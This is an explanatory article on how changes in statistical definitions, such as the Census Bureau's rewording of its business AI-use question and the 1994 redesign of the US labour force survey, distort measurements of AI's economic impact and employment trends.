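# How changing definitions in official statistics affect the measurement of AI's economic impact

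## What official statistics count, and how their meaning changes

Official statistics are figures that government agencies publish regularly on matters such as jobs, prices and output. They are the main evidence on whether artificial intelligence (AI) is displacing workers or raising productivity. Similar questions predate AI. According to *Industry Productivity Measures*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government published *Hand and Machine Labor*, a study of 60 manufacturing industries, in 1898 after members of Congress grew worried that machinery was displacing human labour.

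Every official statistic depends on definitions, such as how many hours of work make a person employed, or whether a company's spending on software is a running cost or an investment. Agencies revise these definitions from time to time, and the figures change as a result. Definitional drift is a gap that develops between a statistic's name and what it counts, either because the rules changed or because the world changed while the rules stayed the same. Both kinds of change can be mistaken for an effect of AI or can hide a real one.

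### Jobs

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS). The Census Bureau conducts this household survey every month for BLS, according to BLS's *Current Population Survey*. The British counterpart to the CPS is the Labour Force Survey (LFS).

BLS's *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey's reference week, whether for an employer or in their own business. People temporarily absent from a job also count, as do people who worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family firm. People are unemployed if they had no job that week, were available for work, and made at least one active attempt to find a job in the previous four weeks. Sending an application counts as an active attempt, but reading job advertisements does not. Workers on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled count as unemployed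 even if they haven't searched, provided they meet the other conditions.

The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force, and the participation rate is its share of the adult population:

participation rate = (employed + unemployed) ÷ adult population × 100

The adult population here means civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The unemployment rate is instead the number of unemployed people as a percentage of the labour force. If 60 out of 100 adults have work, 4 are looking for it and 36 are doing neither, participation is 64% and unemployment is 6.3%. If two of the four stop applying and only browse job listings, unemployment falls to 3.2% without anyone finding a job, and participation falls to 62%.

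An illustrator who loses a salaried job to an image generator but picks up three hours of commissions a week still counts as employed. An unemployed illustrator who stops looking for work leaves the labour force, which lowers the unemployment rate. BLS publishes broader rates that add people who have stopped searching and people working part-time because they cannot get full-time work, but the headline rate counts neither group as unemployed.

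### Output, prices and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) comes from the national accounts, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles in the United States. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) defines GDP as the market value of the goods, services and structures that the economy produces in a given period. Statisticians can calculate it in three ways, by adding up final users' spending, the incomes and other costs of production, or the value added in each industry. Value added is an industry's output minus its intermediate inputs, which are the goods and services it buys and uses up in production. A tyre fitted to a new car is an intermediate input, so BEA subtracts its value from the carmaker's output. Otherwise the tyre would count twice, once at the tyre plant and again in the car.

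In 2007, US gross output, which double-counts intermediate inputs, was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion. GDP includes investment but excludes intermediate inputs, so a rule that moves a type of spending from intermediate inputs to investment raises GDP even if no one produces more. The Bureau of Economic Analysis made this change for software in 1999 and for research and development in 2013.

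GDP in dollars also rises when prices rise, so most claims about growth use real GDP, the volume of output. Nobody can observe this volume directly for a whole economy, so BEA calculates it using price indexes, which are called deflators when used this way. If spending on a product grows by 10% and its deflator by 4%, the volume has grown by about 5.8% (1.10 ÷ 1.04). Better quality counts as more volume, so statisticians also have to judge how much better this year's product is than last year's. This is difficult for a chatbot subscription whose price stays the same while the model behind it changes.

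Labour productivity is the volume of output divided by hours worked. BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology* describes a change in it as the part of the change in output that hours do not explain. Better technology is one of several possible causes, along with better management and more equipment per worker. BLS starts from BEA's GDP and removes government, households and non-profit bodies. BEA estimates their output mainly from what they pay their staff, a method that shows little or no productivity growth even when efficiency improves. Because government is excluded, an AI system that halved the staff time a tax office needs would not appear in the headline productivity figure.

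BLS estimates hours worked from several sources. According to the calculation chapter of its *Office of Productivity and Technology*, it starts with hours paid, from a survey of employers. It then uses a ratio from a second survey to remove paid leave and a ratio from the CPS, a household survey, to account for off-the-clock work by salaried staff. Finally, it adds the hours of the self-employed and of unpaid family workers. Problems in the CPS can therefore affect the productivity figures too.

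For small changes, growth in productivity is close to a simple subtraction:

productivity growth ≈ output growth − hours growth

Labour productivity growth is roughly growth in money output minus growth in the deflator and growth in hours worked, so an error in any of the three passes fully into the result. Suppose money output grows by 5%, the deflator by 2% and hours by 1%, giving published productivity growth of 2%. If price statisticians missed half a point of quality improvement, prices really rose by 1.5% and productivity by 2.5%. The error is tiny relative to the size of the economy but equals a fifth of true productivity growth. Overstating growth in hours by half a point would also lower published productivity growth by half a point. Understating it by that amount would cancel the price error, and the published figure would be right by chance.

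Errors distort measured productivity growth only if they change over time. If an agency misses 5% of all hours every year, the error affects its estimate of the level of productivity but not of its growth.

### An invented automation rate

A statistical definition is obsolete if it has stayed the same while the activity it was written for has changed. For example, a statistics office might ask firms every year from 2000 whether they use industrial robots, and publish the share answering yes as the "automation rate". If firms handed invoicing, translation and customer queries to software over the next two decades, the rate could still stay near 12%, because the survey counts only robots. It would then no longer measure what most people now mean by automation.

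In 2026 the office corrects this by asking about robots or software that carries out tasks without a person. The rate jumps to 41%, although firms did little new that year. This is a break in series, a point after which figures can't be compared with earlier ones because the definition or method changed. Anyone who treats the two sets of figures as one series will see an automation boom that did not happen. The US Census Bureau made a broadly similar change in 2025, when it reworded its business survey question on AI use.

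Updating the obsolete definition caused the break in the series, so the statistical office could not have avoided both problems. A break is easier to spot than an obsolete definition because it has a date and usually a footnote. An obsolete definition produces a flat line that readers can mistake for evidence that nothing is happening.

### Splitting an observed change

When a definition changes between two readings, the difference between them has three parts:

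observed change = real change + effect of the changed definition + change in measurement error

Real change is the difference between the first and second periods in a perfect count under the old definition. The effect of the changed definition is the difference, in the second period, between a perfect count under the new definition and one under the old. Measurement error is everything that makes an actual survey differ from a perfect count, such as chance in sampling, nonresponse, and the way interviewers ask the questions.

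In *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017) write each estimate as the sum of the true value, a bias caused by the survey method, and sampling error. While the method stays the same, a constant bias goes unnoticed because it cancels when one period's estimate is subtracted from the next. When the method changes, the difference between the old and new biases enters the series and looks like a real change in what is being measured.

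Some invented numbers show the difficulty. A survey puts employment at 600,000 in one year and 590,000 in the next. In between, the agency stopped counting people with under five hours of work a week and began counting all unpaid family helpers, so even the direction of the effect is unclear. At least three accounts fit the fall of 10,000:

| Account | Real change | Changed definition | Measurement error | Observed change |
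|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs are disappearing | −10,000 | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Employment is growing | +2,000 | −15,000 | +3,000 | −10,000 |
| Losses are worse than they look | −18,000 | +5,000 | +3,000 | −10,000 |

The published series alone can't separate real change, the effect of the new definition and measurement error, because it provides one equation with three unknowns. One source of further information is a parallel run, in which the agency collects the old and new versions of a survey at the same time. For example, a second random sample, interviewed in the second year under the old rules, might give 605,000, compared with 590,000 under the new ones. Both samples describe the same population in the same year, so the difference of 15,000 is the effect of the new definition, give or take sampling error. The remaining rise of 5,000 combines real change and measurement error, and the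 agency needs an outside source to separate them. If tax records show that 2,000 more people were in work, the other 3,000 is error.

Real surveys produce reversals like this. *Quality procedures for survey transitions* (Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton, 2008) describes a Dutch telephone survey of satisfaction with the police that was replaced by a new design, with both versions running in 2005 and 2006. The old survey put satisfaction at 61.8% in 2005 and 63.4% in 2006, and the new one put it at 52.4% and 55.1%. Comparing the old figure for 2005 with the new figure for 2006 would show a drop of more than six points, even though each survey on its own showed a small rise. The gap between the surveys arose partly because the old one missed people without a listed telephone number, among them many young people and members of ethnic minorities, who were less satisfied with the police.

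An agency doesn't need a parallel run when only a classification changes, such as a list of industries, because it can code the same answers under both versions and compare them. If the questions or the way of interviewing change, it has to collect the data twice. This is expensive because a precise result often takes a second sample nearly as large as the regular one. Van den Brakel and colleagues report that Statistics Netherlands had no budget for this when it redesigned its crime survey in 2005. The number of reported offences rose sharply and unexpectedly, while a ministry was trying to reduce crime.

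In such cases, the fallback is a statistical model that projects the old trend forward and attributes the jump at the switch to the redesign. This works only if nothing real changed at that moment. Otherwise, van den Brakel and colleagues warn, the model will wrongly attribute the real change to the redesign. This is a serious weakness for measuring AI's effects, because a fast-spreading technology could easily change a trend in the same year that an agency redesigns its survey.

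None of these methods can detect a definition that has become obsolete without being changed, because there is no effect of a change to measure and no new version to run in parallel. Only an outside source can show that the statistic no longer counts what its name describes.

### Why agencies revise, and how often

Statisticians therefore have good reason to leave their surveys unchanged, and they mostly do so for as long as they can. But definitions and methods become outdated, and money runs short. The response rate of the Dutch travel survey, for instance, fell to about 55% before a redesign in the late 1990s raised it above 70%.

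Agencies have to balance relevance, which means measuring what people now want to know, against comparability, which means keeping a statistic's meaning the same over time. Both aims appear in the rules for the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the list of occupations that US federal agencies use. BLS's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* gives relevance and accuracy as the reasons for periodic revision, while the last of the list's ten principles, new in 2018, calls for continuity over time as far as possible. The right balance depends on the question. Finding out whether AI has changed the trend in employment requires comparable figures from before and after. Comparability with 2015 matters very little for counting the firms that use AI today, which requires a definition that fits today's AI.

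Official statistical standards change slowly. The SOC dates from 1977 and was revised in 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. The next revision is due in 2028, and the government intends to consider revisions every ten years after that. The 2018 revision took more than five years. Planning for 2028 began in late 2023, and in September 2025 the committee in charge was still reviewing responses to its first call for suggestions, according to BLS's *Standard Occupational Classification*. The System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for measuring GDP, was not updated between 2008 and 2025. *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth* (Riley, 2025) argues that measures of GDP, prices and productivity are failing to keep up with technology, and that assessments of the world's economies may be off by trillions of dollars as a result.

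AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few weeks or months. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four years after the current occupation list took effect and more than five years before its replacement. If the ten-year schedule holds, the categories the committee chooses for 2028 will remain in use until 2038.

Agencies need not revise their definitions as quickly as AI changes, because each revision risks another break in the series. An agency that rewrote its definitions with every generation of models would soon have no series long enough to compare over time. Some definitions also stay useful much longer than others. The one-hour rule for employment is based on paid time, not tools, so AI has created no reason to change it. A question about robots, or an occupation defined by tasks that software is taking over, becomes outdated much sooner.

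## The US business survey question on AI use

The US Census Bureau asked its first regular question on business use of AI for just over two years before replacing it. The question was part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the main source of figures on how many American firms use AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025), the sample of about 1.2 million businesses represents every kind of employer except farms. The Bureau splits the sample into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks, so it reaches each firm once every 12 weeks. The headline rate is the share of firms that use AI, so a nail salon with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000.

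### A question about production

The Census Bureau began trying to count firms that use AI in 2018, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024). In that year's Annual Business Survey, it asked about five technologies, including machine learning, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, but did not mention AI. Some firms may therefore have reported vehicles or voice systems with no AI in them. Slightly under 6% of firms used at least one of the five. The 2019 survey named and defined AI, and the estimate was 3.2%. Both figures describe the years around 2017, so the change of question probably explains more of the difference than any real change in use.

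When the Bureau added AI to the BTOS in September 2023, it asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The online form linked to the Annual Business Survey's definition of AI, which covered a broad range of technologies, including data analytics and text analytics, and did not specify a purpose, so the restriction to production came only from the question's wording. According to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), the Bureau chose this conservative framing to capture significant use. Bonney and colleagues warned at the time that the figures might leave out incidental uses and AI embedded in other companies' software.

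The first reading was 3.7% of firms. It reached 5.4% in February 2024 and about 10% by the autumn of 2025.

By then the Bureau had found that the question wasn't working as intended. In 2025 it tested new AI questions in two rounds of interviews that ended on 20 June, according to *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*, a filing on the survey. According to the Bureau's explanation for the eventual rewording, quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, some respondents did not think of their business as producing goods or services, so they assumed the question was not for them. Others answered no, then mentioned later in the interview that they used AI for hiring, project management, accounting or research.

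The question could miss AI use through measurement error or because of its definition. An accountancy firm that uses AI on its clients' books but answers no, because it doesn't believe it "produces" anything, has misread the question, and its answer is measurement error. A furniture maker that uses AI only to screen job applicants and answers no has answered correctly, because the definition left out AI use outside production.

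From 17 November 2025, the Bureau asked instead about AI use "in any of its business functions", with the same examples as before. On 4 December 2025 it published the first results, an AI use rate of 17.3%, as the start of a new series.

| Wording | Periods covered | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to 5 October 2025 | 3.7% | about 10% |
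| AI "in any of its business functions" | 3 November 2025 to 4 October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | from 5 October 2026 | 24.2% | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |

The readings since November 2025 come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The third wording of the question follows a presidential order that renamed AI.

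### Joining the old series to the new

The reported share of American firms using AI rose by about seven percentage points between early October and mid-November 2025, when the survey question's wording changed. Almost nobody thinks adoption grew that much in those weeks, but it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the new wording because the two published series don't overlap. The old wording was last used for the two weeks ending 5 October and the new wording was first used for the two weeks ending 16 November, with a government shutdown in between. The Bureau has not published results for both wordings over the same period, although splitting the roughly 20,000 replies from one two-week period between them would have measured the difference to within about one percentage point.

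That leaves a splice, a calculation that joins an old series to a new one. The two simplest kinds use a fixed ratio and a fixed difference:

ratio splice: estimate on the new basis = old figure × (17.3 ÷ 10)

difference splice: estimate on the new basis = old figure + (17.3 − 10)

For September 2023, the ratio splice gives 3.7 × 1.73, or 6.4%. The difference splice gives 3.7 + 7.3, or 11.0%.

| Series | September 2023 | Autumn 2025 | Rise in points | Multiple |
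|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording, as published | 3.7% | 10% | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Ratio splice | 6.4% | 17.3% | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| Difference splice | 11.0% | 17.3% | 6.3 | 1.6 |

A ratio splice keeps the old series' percentage growth but changes its growth in percentage points. A difference splice does the reverse. Each also implies a different history for firms that used AI only outside production. Under the ratio splice, their share of all firms grew in proportion to that of other AI users, from 2.7% in 2023 to 7.3% in 2025. Under the difference splice, their share was 7.3% throughout, so in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, they already outnumbered firms that reported using AI in production by about two to one.

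The choice of splice affects conclusions about 2026, although both methods use the same published figures and are arithmetically correct. Between November 2025 and early October 2026, the rate under the second wording rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, a pace of nearly 50% a year. The ratio splice implies earlier growth of roughly 60% a year, so growth in adoption would have slowed a little in proportional terms. The difference splice implies earlier growth of roughly 25% a year, so the pace would have doubled.

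Industry figures mildly support the difference splice but don't settle the matter. Allen compared five large industries across the break and found the smallest proportional increase in professional services (47%, or 10.6 points) and the largest in manufacturing (159%, or 7.5 points). Multiplying the old figures by the national ratio of 1.73 gives about 39% for professional services and 8% for manufacturing, compared with 33% and 12% under the new question. Adding 7.3 points to each old figure gets closer, at about 30% and 12%. But this comparison covers different industries at one moment, and a rule that works across industries in 2025 may not work for the whole country in 2023. The assumption of 7.3% of firms in 2023 still looks too high. A reasonable estimate for September 2023 on the new basis is somewhere around 6% to 11%.

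Both splices also attribute the whole 7.3-point jump to the new wording, although six weeks passed between the readings. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a trend to the old series alone and found that it was rising by 4.4 points a year by the end. At that pace, it would have risen by about half a point in six weeks, so the new wording probably accounts for closer to 6.8 points.

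The old series is still useful for measuring trends, because no splice is needed within a single wording. Poleg used it to show that adoption sped up around August 2024, from a pace of 1.2 percentage points a year. He estimated the turning point from the data, so its date is approximate, but other evidence is consistent with it. Goldschlag, a co-author of the 2024 Census paper who now writes for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, looked at a companion question on whether firms expected to use AI within six months. Those expectations began to climb in August 2024, and actual use began to climb at the start of 2025.

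In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of the Census data under the heading "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the rate for firms with 250 or more employees had slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The old series ended a few weeks after the chart appeared. When Willison, a software developer, updated the chart, the rate for the same group was about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October, both under the second wording. These figures make a lasting decline very unlikely, but they can't show whether the summer dip was a real pause or sampling noise, which a few more months of the old question might have shown.

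### The comparison with Europe

Before the question was reworded, the BTOS put AI adoption among US firms at 5% to 7%, while surveys of workers found that 35% to 40% used AI on the job. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), researchers in several early papers took the low firm figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through businesses. They then had to explain why workers had adopted AI faster than their employers, and what this meant for productivity. International comparisons were also puzzling, because American workers reported more AI use than European workers, but American firms reported less than European firms.

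The European figures come from a survey that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates in 32 countries. Firms see a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and report whether they use any of them for any business purpose and, if so, which purposes. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production processes, compared with 35% in marketing and sales and 31% in organising the business. On average across countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it for production.

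The St. Louis Fed economists used this relationship to estimate how many American firms would report using AI if asked a broad question. In early 2025 about 7% of American firms reported using AI in production, compared with an EU average of about 4%. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. Applying the European pattern to the American rate gives an estimate of 34% using AI for any purpose. That is about the same as the rate in the Netherlands and among the highest in Europe, which suggests that American firms had never lagged behind.

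When the Census Bureau did ask a broad question, it got 17%, half the prediction. The gap is wider than that, because the production rate had risen to 10% by October 2025, which implies 45% on the European pattern. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the economists found that this explained little of the gap. They suspect the question format is the cause, because a manager who reads a list of eight specific technologies may recognise one that the word "AI" didn't bring to mind.

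Another likely reason is that many firms read the production wording in the old American question loosely. If they had read it strictly, the rise from 10% to 17% would mean that nearly six in ten firms that use AI use it in production. But in a later set of BTOS questions, production was among the least common functions for AI, and sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of users. Many firms that said yes to the old question were therefore probably thinking of marketing, or of AI use in general. The first set of detailed questions, in 2023-24, supports this reading, because it also asked about producing goods or services, and the application AI users ticked most often was marketing automation. European firms have less room to read the word loosely because they pick production from a list of purposes. If this is right, we should not expect the European ratio of five to one to hold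 in the American data.

The early papers were therefore wrong to treat 5% to 7% as the rate at which firms had taken up AI, but wording explains only some of the gap between surveys of firms and surveys of workers. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute the gap mostly to the question, while Allen gives more weight to who is counted. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but 56% of employment, and they are the heaviest users of AI, so a survey of workers will find more AI use than a survey that counts every firm once. In the Census figures for the winter of 2025-26, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Weighting by employment thus raised the figure by 14 points, about twice as much as the rewording had, which suggests that Allen has a point.

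Even that doesn't explain every difference between surveys. In November 2025, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of business executives estimated that firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce. Allen suggests that executives may know more than the person who fills in a Census form, or may feel some pressure to say that their company uses AI, but does not choose between these explanations.

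### AI and headcount

The BTOS also provides some of the most direct evidence on whether AI is eliminating jobs. In two temporary supplements to the survey, the Bureau has asked firms that use AI how it affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the two sets of answers.

| | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
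|---|---|---|
| AI increased employment | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| AI decreased employment | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| Firms using AI | about 5% | about 18% |
| What counted as use | producing goods or services | any business function |
| Response rate | about 16% | about 10% |

The economist Tabarrok concludes that very few firms using AI have so far reported any change in headcount because of AI. Each supplement supports this conclusion on its own. Both samples are large (about 164,500 firms in the first and 117,000 in the second), and he reports that weighting by employment gives essentially the same result.

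The comparison between the two supplements is much weaker, because the question about headcount stayed the same while the group of firms answering it changed. The first supplement counted a firm as an AI user if it used AI in producing goods or services. The second also counted firms that used AI only for other tasks, such as editing emails. These firms seldom have reason to report that AI changed their staffing, so adding them lowers the "decreased" share. Suppose that by late 2025, 3% of firms using AI in production had cut jobs because of it, up from 2.6%, but only 0.6% of the newly counted users had. With about seven newly counted users for every ten production users, the overall share would be 2.0%, which is what the Bureau found. The published figure would have fallen even though AI-related job cuts had become more common among firms using AI in production.

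The trend is different again when the base is all firms and not only AI users. Firms reporting a decrease rose from roughly 0.13% of all firms (2.6% of 5%) to roughly 0.36% (2.0% of 18%). Some of this near tripling reflects the broader definition of an AI user, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much.

The answers on tasks have the same problem. In the first supplement, 26.6% of AI users said that AI was doing tasks employees used to do. In the second, two years later, Tabarrok reports that only 10% did. The drop probably reflects a wider user base and the Bureau's revision of the task question, rather than a decline in AI's ability to take over work. Among firms that had handed tasks to AI, the share describing the number of tasks as large rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. This suggests that firms replacing employees' work with AI were replacing more of it, though the firms in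 the two supplements may not be comparable here either.

The second supplement also provides more useful evidence, because it allows comparisons between firms within one survey. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that firms were more likely to report employment decreases if they used AI in more business functions and invested more in adapting their operations to it. After accounting for these factors, they found no significant link between employment decreases and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. These are correlations, and decreases were rare overall. But they suggest that a count dominated by light users provides little information about the firms where decreases are most likely.

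Neither supplement counts jobs. A firm that would have hired ten people without AI but hired none may well answer "no change", and a business that closed because a competitor used AI cannot respond.

### Whether the Bureau was right to change it

Ramp, a company that sells software for managing business spending, had been calling for a new question for nearly a year. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, argued that "goods and services" was economists' language that confused ordinary respondents, and that the old wording left out finance, sales and customer service, where he expected AI to affect productivity first. Ramp has a commercial interest in the subject because it publishes a rival index of AI adoption based on its customers' spending. The index stood at 46.6% in December 2025, but those customers are not a random sample of American firms. The Bureau's own interviews support Kharazian's argument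 about the wording, which doesn't depend on the index.

A Census Bureau economist who worked on the survey objected to the change, telling Kharazian that it meant starting again and losing the ability to track the growth of adoption from 2023 to 2025. Generative AI first reached most offices in those years, and no one can go back and ask the broader question about them. Some critics also expected the new wording to count weaker uses of AI. Goldschlag compares a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. Both now count as users, "but clearly not in the same way".

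Kharazian goes too far in saying that a new question makes the old data essentially worthless, since the old series still shows the acceleration of 2024-25. But the objection is an argument for keeping the old question alongside the new one for a while, and it is hard to answer. The survey form takes about nine minutes, and one more yes-or-no question would add little to it. The Bureau could have put the old question to some of the panels for a few months, which would have preserved the trend and still given it the better measure.

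Eleven months later the Bureau changed the question again, this time because of an executive order rather than for measurement reasons. President Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026, replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). From 19 October the Bureau asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", adding in brackets that this was formerly AI. It also replaced the examples, which had included machine learning and voice recognition, with business uses such as data analysis, marketing, coding and customer service.

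The headline rate barely moved, from 24.6% in the last reading under the old name to 24.2% and then 25.0%. More firms seem unsure of the answer. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) put the "do not know" share at 13.9%, compared with the 10% to 11% that Allen found at the end of 2025, but no one has established that the new name is the cause. The Bureau includes these firms in the total from which it calculates the rate, so a firm that uses AI but becomes unsure lowers the published figure even if its use hasn't changed. The new examples could raise the figure by reminding firms of uses they had forgotten. The nearly flat readings are consistent with the rewording having no effect, or with the effects of the new name and the new examples roughly cancelling out.

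## Who counts as employed: the 1994 US redesign and the 2013 international standard

The Census Bureau replaced its question on AI use without asking both versions over the same period. BLS was much more careful when it redesigned the CPS, its monthly household survey, in January 1994. It ran the old and new surveys side by side for 18 months, but its first estimate of how the redesign affected measured unemployment was still badly wrong.

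### Questions written in 1967

Before the 1994 redesign, the CPS questionnaire had hardly changed since 1967. According to *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, by Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, interviewers began by asking what the person had been doing for most of the previous week, and chose the suggested answers to suit the person's apparent situation. Someone who seemed to be a homemaker might hear "keeping house, or something else", and a young person might hear "going to school". Interviewers then asked about any work, "not counting work around the house". A woman who kept a shop's books from her kitchen for ten hours a week could easily conclude that her job didn't count.

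Since 1994, interviewers have asked whether anyone in the household has a business or a farm, and then whether each person did any work for pay or profit last week. The definition of employment stayed the same. The new wording was meant to help people apply it correctly.

The old question about layoffs had become obsolete because people's use of the word had changed. To BLS, people on layoff are waiting for their employer to call them back, and most Americans used the word that way in the 1960s. By the late 1980s, most used it to mean losing a job permanently, according to *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller 1998). The new questionnaire therefore asks whether the employer has given a return date or, if not, any indication of a recall within six months. In tests, these questions ruled out nearly 60% of the people who had first said they were on layoff. About half of those ruled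 out had been looking for work, so they still counted as unemployed if they were available to start.

Interviewers also switched from paper to laptops, which could display the previous month's answers. Under the old method, they asked about occupation again each month, and small differences in how a job was described could put the same person in a different category. In a 1991 test, 39% of respondents appeared to change occupation from one month to the next. When interviewers instead asked whether the job was still the same, the figure was 7%, close to the true rate of about 6% to 7%. Most of the apparent movement between occupations had been measurement error, which makes it much harder to tell whether a technology is pushing people out of particular jobs.

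### Discouraged workers

Discouraged workers are people outside the labour force who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe they won't find one. In 1979 a national commission criticised how BLS identified them. The definition relied on a person's stated wish for work, and BLS inferred from other answers whether the person could take a job.

The 1994 redesign added two conditions for counting someone as a discouraged worker. The person must now have looked for work in the past year, or since their last job if that ended more recently, and must say they are available to start work. The average count for 1993 was 1,127,000 under the old survey and 424,000 under the new one, which was tested that year.

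The stricter definition explains most of that 62% fall. Cohany and colleagues found that the new survey produced a lower count even when they applied the old definition to its answers. Polivka and Miller later estimated that the redesign halved the proportion of people outside the labour force who counted as discouraged.

The one-year limit could make the count of discouraged workers misleading if AI permanently removed an occupation. People who gave up looking would enter the count and then drop out of it a year after their last search, even if none had found work. The count would rise and then fall, much as it would in a recovery. The participation rate would show the loss for as long as they stayed out of the labour force.

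### Why the first estimate was wrong

From July 1992 to December 1993, BLS and the Census Bureau tested the new questionnaire on about 12,000 households a month, while the regular CPS kept using the old one with 60,000. In 1993 the unemployment rate averaged 7.3% in the parallel survey and 6.8% in the CPS. The gap was larger for women (7.1% against 6.5%) than for men (7.4% against 7.1%).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) concluded that the redesign would raise the published unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. The Current Population Survey was also about to adopt new population controls, as it did again in 2026. These controls are outside estimates of population to which BLS weights the survey's results. After allowing for the new controls and other differences in design, BLS put the combined effect at 0.56 of a percentage point.

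In January 1994 the CPS sample switched to the new questions, and the 12,000 parallel households switched to the old ones, which they answered until May. Unemployment remained higher among the parallel households, even though they were now answering the old questions. If the new questions raised measured unemployment, the CPS should have shown the higher rate.

Polivka and Miller explained this by separating two effects. One, M, is the effect of the new method. The other, P, is the effect of anything else that made the parallel survey's results differ from those of the CPS, whichever questionnaire it used. Before the swap the two effects added together, and afterwards they worked in opposite directions:

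gap before the swap = P + M

gap after the swap = P − M

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving gives M, and adding the two lines and halving gives P. Polivka and Miller used a fuller statistical model built on the same logic and estimated M at 0.079 of a percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and P at 0.41. These values imply a gap of about 0.49 before the swap, almost exactly what BLS had seen, and about 0.33 after it. More than four-fifths of the apparent effect of the new questions therefore came from the parallel survey itself.

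Supervisors suggested that one reason was CPS interviewers' larger caseloads, which left them less time than interviewers on the parallel survey to pursue households that didn't respond at first. The parallel survey also used a different sample design, borrowed from a national survey of crime victims, and people may have behaved differently because they knew they were part of an experiment.

The calculation assumes that each questionnaire worked the same way before and after the swap. This is open to doubt, because 88% of the parallel households interviewed in January 1994 had already answered the new questions and may have carried over habits. Polivka and Miller reply that any such carryover should have made the gap shrink or change sign over the following months, which didn't happen. Better support comes from a separate estimate that used employers' payroll data and unemployment insurance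 claims instead of the parallel households. The estimated effect of the changes in method and weights was about 0.08 of a point.

A parallel run measures the effect of a new questionnaire only if the two surveys are otherwise alike. BLS's two surveys were not, and it discovered this only by swapping their questionnaires. In 1994, an analyst who trusted the first estimate and subtracted half a percentage point from the new unemployment rate to make it comparable with 1993 would have removed more than 600,000 people from the unemployment count. The same problem could arise with the planned online version of the CPS.

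### What the redesign did change

The total unemployment rate was almost unaffected, but many of the figures behind it moved. Polivka and Miller estimated these effects after removing the influence of the parallel survey:

| Measure | Average for 1993, old method | Effect of the redesign, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 6.8% | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Women's participation rate | 57.9% | +0.95 |
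| Men's participation rate | 75.2% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Share of the unemployed who were returning to the labour force | 24.6% | +7.8 |
| Share of the unemployed who were entering it for the first time | 10.0% | −4.0 |
| Share of the unemployed out of work for 15 weeks or more | 34.9% | +5.6 |
| Share of the employed working part-time | 17.5% | +1.7 |
| Share of the employed working part-time for economic reasons | 5.3% | −1.0 |

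The new questions added about 750,000 women to the employment count, many of them probably in casual jobs or family businesses. The shift from first-time entrants to returners is partly due to a small change in definition. The old survey did not count past jobs that were part-time or had lasted less than two weeks, so it classified some people with work experience as first-time entrants.

The measured length of unemployment changed mainly because recording improved. Under the old method, interviewers asked people each month how many weeks they had been looking. Of those who were unemployed two months running, only 15% gave a second answer exactly four weeks longer than the first. The computer now adds the four or five weeks between interviews automatically, and people can answer in months or years if that is easier.

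People working part-time for economic reasons are those who work fewer than 35 hours a week because business is slow or they can't find a full-time job. BLS used to infer from their reasons that they wanted full-time work. In the 1994 redesign, it began asking those who usually work part-time whether they wanted full-time work and could take it, and the group shrank by about a fifth.

Someone who compared 1993 with 1994 without adjusting for the redesign would have seen women moving into work, long-term unemployment rising and involuntary part-time work falling, and could easily have found an economic explanation for each. Among unemployed people who had worked before, the proportion from manufacturing also fell by about 9% and the proportion from services rose by about 9%, so job losses could have appeared to be spreading from factories to offices.

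BLS did not revise its published figures for earlier years, so the break remains in the official series. Polivka and Miller provide both ratios and fixed differences for joining most of the old figures to the new ones. They recommend the ratios for comparisons over long periods, because a fixed number of points may be too large or too small for years when the level was very different. The Census Bureau's AI series can be joined in the same two ways.

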